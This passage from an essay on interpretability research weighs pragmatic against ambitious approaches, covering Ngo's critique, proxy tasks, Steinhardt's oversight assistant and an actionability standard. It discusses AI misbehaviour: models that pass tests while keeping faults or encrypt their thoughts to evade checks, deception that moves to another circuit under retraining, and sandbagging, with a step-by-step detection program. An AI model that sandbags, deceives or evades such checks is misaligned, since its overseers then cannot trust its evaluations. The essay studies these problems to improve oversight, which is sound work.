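In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center made part of this disagreement easier to test by publishing *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that nobody had yet interpreted. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while GPT-2 small has more than 80,000 times as many. A model's parameters would fit on a few sheets of paper, so Shah's objection about too much detail hardly applies. If researchers can't fully explain these networks, they have little reason to expect success with a large one. Explaining them would be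 much weaker evidence that large networks can be fully understood, because small networks may lack the messy, overlapping mechanisms that Shah worries about.

One commenter on Gao's post wanted to start a laboratory on this principle, which would fully understand models with one layer, then two, then four. Leading models would have advanced a long way before the laboratory reached them.

### Ngo's objection to planning for impact

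Richard Ngo objected to how DeepMind's team chose its projects. He thought that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He had made much the same argument to Segerie in 2023, but this time he used Newton and Darwin as examples.

He also complained more broadly that a generation of safety researchers no longer even aimed to solve the problem. In his view, they looked for small improvements, and from the outside "everyone sure seems to have given up". He later clarified that he mainly meant other work, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of it.

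One person pointed out in reply that many people do expect small improvements to reduce the risk substantially, and that nearly all progress happens this way. Another asked whether curiosity had caused the trouble in the first place, since it drove so much AI progress. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when it began to pursue more legible measures of success.

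That answer complicates the critics' claim that interpretability grew because its projects were legible. Ngo fears that scoring everything by tasks would make the field even more legible and less likely to discover anything deep.

DeepMind's team didn't deny that basic science might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. They argued only that the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards pragmatism, because so many already preferred the alternative. When they asked themselves whether they were just giving up, they answered, "Maybe?" They had given up on complete reverse-engineering but didn't think making advanced AI safe required it.

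Ngo also chose these examples with hindsight. Many other curious people presumably spent years on work that led nowhere, and a funder in 1840 would have struggled to tell Darwin apart from them.

### How a proxy task can mislead

Researchers can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal behind it. DeepMind's team acknowledges this weakness in the hidden-objective audit, one of its favourite proxy tasks. Searching the training data worked well in that audit, but the team found it highly unclear whether the same approach would work on a real hidden goal.

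They recommend that researchers attack their own results, test on different data and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. This is good advice, but a researcher whose method has just won has little incentive to follow it. Having independent auditors design the next test would be a stronger safeguard.

A more worrying problem, which Amodei raised about his scan, is that a model may learn to pass a test while keeping its faults. One of Gao's defenders argued that this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be. On this view, someone who understood the cause of a fault could remove it, instead of adjusting the model until the test stopped detecting the fault. Another commenter thought that in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test.

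Better understanding would probably increase what interpretability can achieve, but researchers could also misuse a circuit as a training target. If developers kept retraining a model until a known deception circuit disappeared, they might only train it to deceive through another circuit.

### Training a model to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce criticized both sides in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that pragmatic researchers neglect how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that ambitious research is very indirect and perhaps impossible. He proposed training an AI assistant to understand the model, then having the assistant explain itself to people.

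His team's first attempt, the Predictive Concept Decoder, has two parts. An encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only this list to predict what the model will do. The team trains both on ordinary web text, then trains the decoder to answer questions. If a user mentions a night shift and a ward, the encoder might list "hospital" and "nurse", and the decoder would have to use those entries to answer a question about what job the model has inferred the user has. A person can inspect the list to see what the answer was based on.

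This closely resembles the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to rebuild activations from a description. Steinhardt's version instead predicts behaviour, which researchers can check more directly. The problem Shah raised about detail becomes less pressing if a machine holds the detail and a person asks for the part that matters. But the person no longer fully understands the network, so this approach gives up much of what Gao wanted.

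Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, set out a much larger version of the plan. His team would write huge numbers of small programs, each of which runs an experiment on a model, and train the assistant to predict their results. His example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test:

1. A language model writes 20 tasks of a given kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
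2. The model under study does each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it.
3. Another language model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program computes gap = (average without the label) − (average with the label) and reports whether it is above 1.5.

If the averages are 7.8 and 6.0, the gap is 1.8 and the program reports sandbagging. The assistant learns to work backwards, proposing kinds of task likely to produce a gap above 1.5. A person can then run the program on those proposals to check any problem the assistant reports, which is an advantage over a description of activations.

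The assistant is harder to trust when it reports nothing, because running the program can't reveal the kinds of task the assistant failed to propose. Steinhardt also argues that the training data can never be wrong, because each program produces its own correct result, but that result is correct only about what the program measured. If the label makes a model write shorter answers, and the judge scores long ones higher, the gap could exceed 1.5 without any sandbagging. Researchers would still have to decide whether each program measures the right thing, and would face the same trouble with proxies as everyone else, on a much larger scale.

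### Judging research by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that applies to any interpretability method. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions with a purpose outside interpretability, and they define an action as a decision that somebody would not otherwise have made. This resembles the standard of consequence, but covers more than safety. It would include making a model more accurate or helping a doctor decide when to trust one.

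Orgad and colleagues rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how well anyone has tested that action. Wang and colleagues' circuit rates low on both, though they value it as groundwork. A 2025 safety audit in which Anthropic analysed Claude's activations rates high on both. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to name the people who could use a finding, carry out the proposed action themselves, and show that it beats ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning without damaging the model's other abilities.

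Many of their success stories are not mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense. In one, researchers estimated which demonstrations had helped or harmed a robot's training, and achieved the best known results with only 33% of the original data. This is a good example of a useful explanation, but it isn't evidence for the value of circuits. They also cite an earlier study, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas. In most of the citations, researchers don't credit the papers with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

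On a strict reading of their definition, an audit that finds no hidden fault isn't actionable if the developer then releases the model as planned, because nobody has made a different decision. This is true even if the audit was excellent and would have stopped a bad release. A fairer test for audits would be whether a different finding would have changed the decision.

### An admission, or a field that found its uses?

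Critics could take the changes at DeepMind and Anthropic as an admission that the earlier investment was too large. DeepMind's team had already said that the investment in SAEs was too large. In December 2025 it added that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach and should be one approach among many instead of the dominant one. The team thought researchers had explained the tidy, prominent parts of what networks do but had made little progress on the long tail of messier rules that also affect the output.

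The more favourable reading is that the field moved to applications once they became possible. Some had to wait, however well or badly researchers had spent the preceding years. Researchers had long predicted that models would behave better when they recognised a test, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. Nobody could have run the Sonnet 4.5 audit in 2022, because no model had the problem then. The natural language autoencoder also had to wait for language models that could write a plausible account of a list of numbers.

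The order of events helps distinguish these readings. DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, six months before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, after SAEs had performed worse than simple baselines. The team was not leaving for a new application, so the first reading fits better for SAEs. Anthropic's team changed its priorities during a year in which it audited several models and investigated real attacks. Lindsey's reasons all concern new needs, which fits the second reading well, though a company has little incentive to announce that its old research programme cost too much.

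Lack of time is another, simpler reason to change priorities. DeepMind's team thought that very powerful AI might plausibly arrive soon. Someone who expected it in twenty years could sensibly begin a ten-year project. If they now expect it in two, the project has lost most of its value, but it wasn't necessarily a bad bet at the start. Dropping a long project for this reason is therefore weak evidence about whether it had been overfunded.

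Not everyone has dropped the ambitious programme. Gao's work at OpenAI continued it after DeepMind had left, and Goodfire has bet on Cammarata's claim that neurons were readable all along. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, which The Information reported, suggest that a leading developer still thinks such work may be worth buying.

The most surprising concession in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is that reverse-engineering may not have been overcrowded in the first place. The team called this objection fair and said it found this "pretty hard to tell". Complete reverse-engineering was a more specific goal than curiosity-driven science. Researchers had often discussed it and once attempted it, but the team didn't know how many were still trying.
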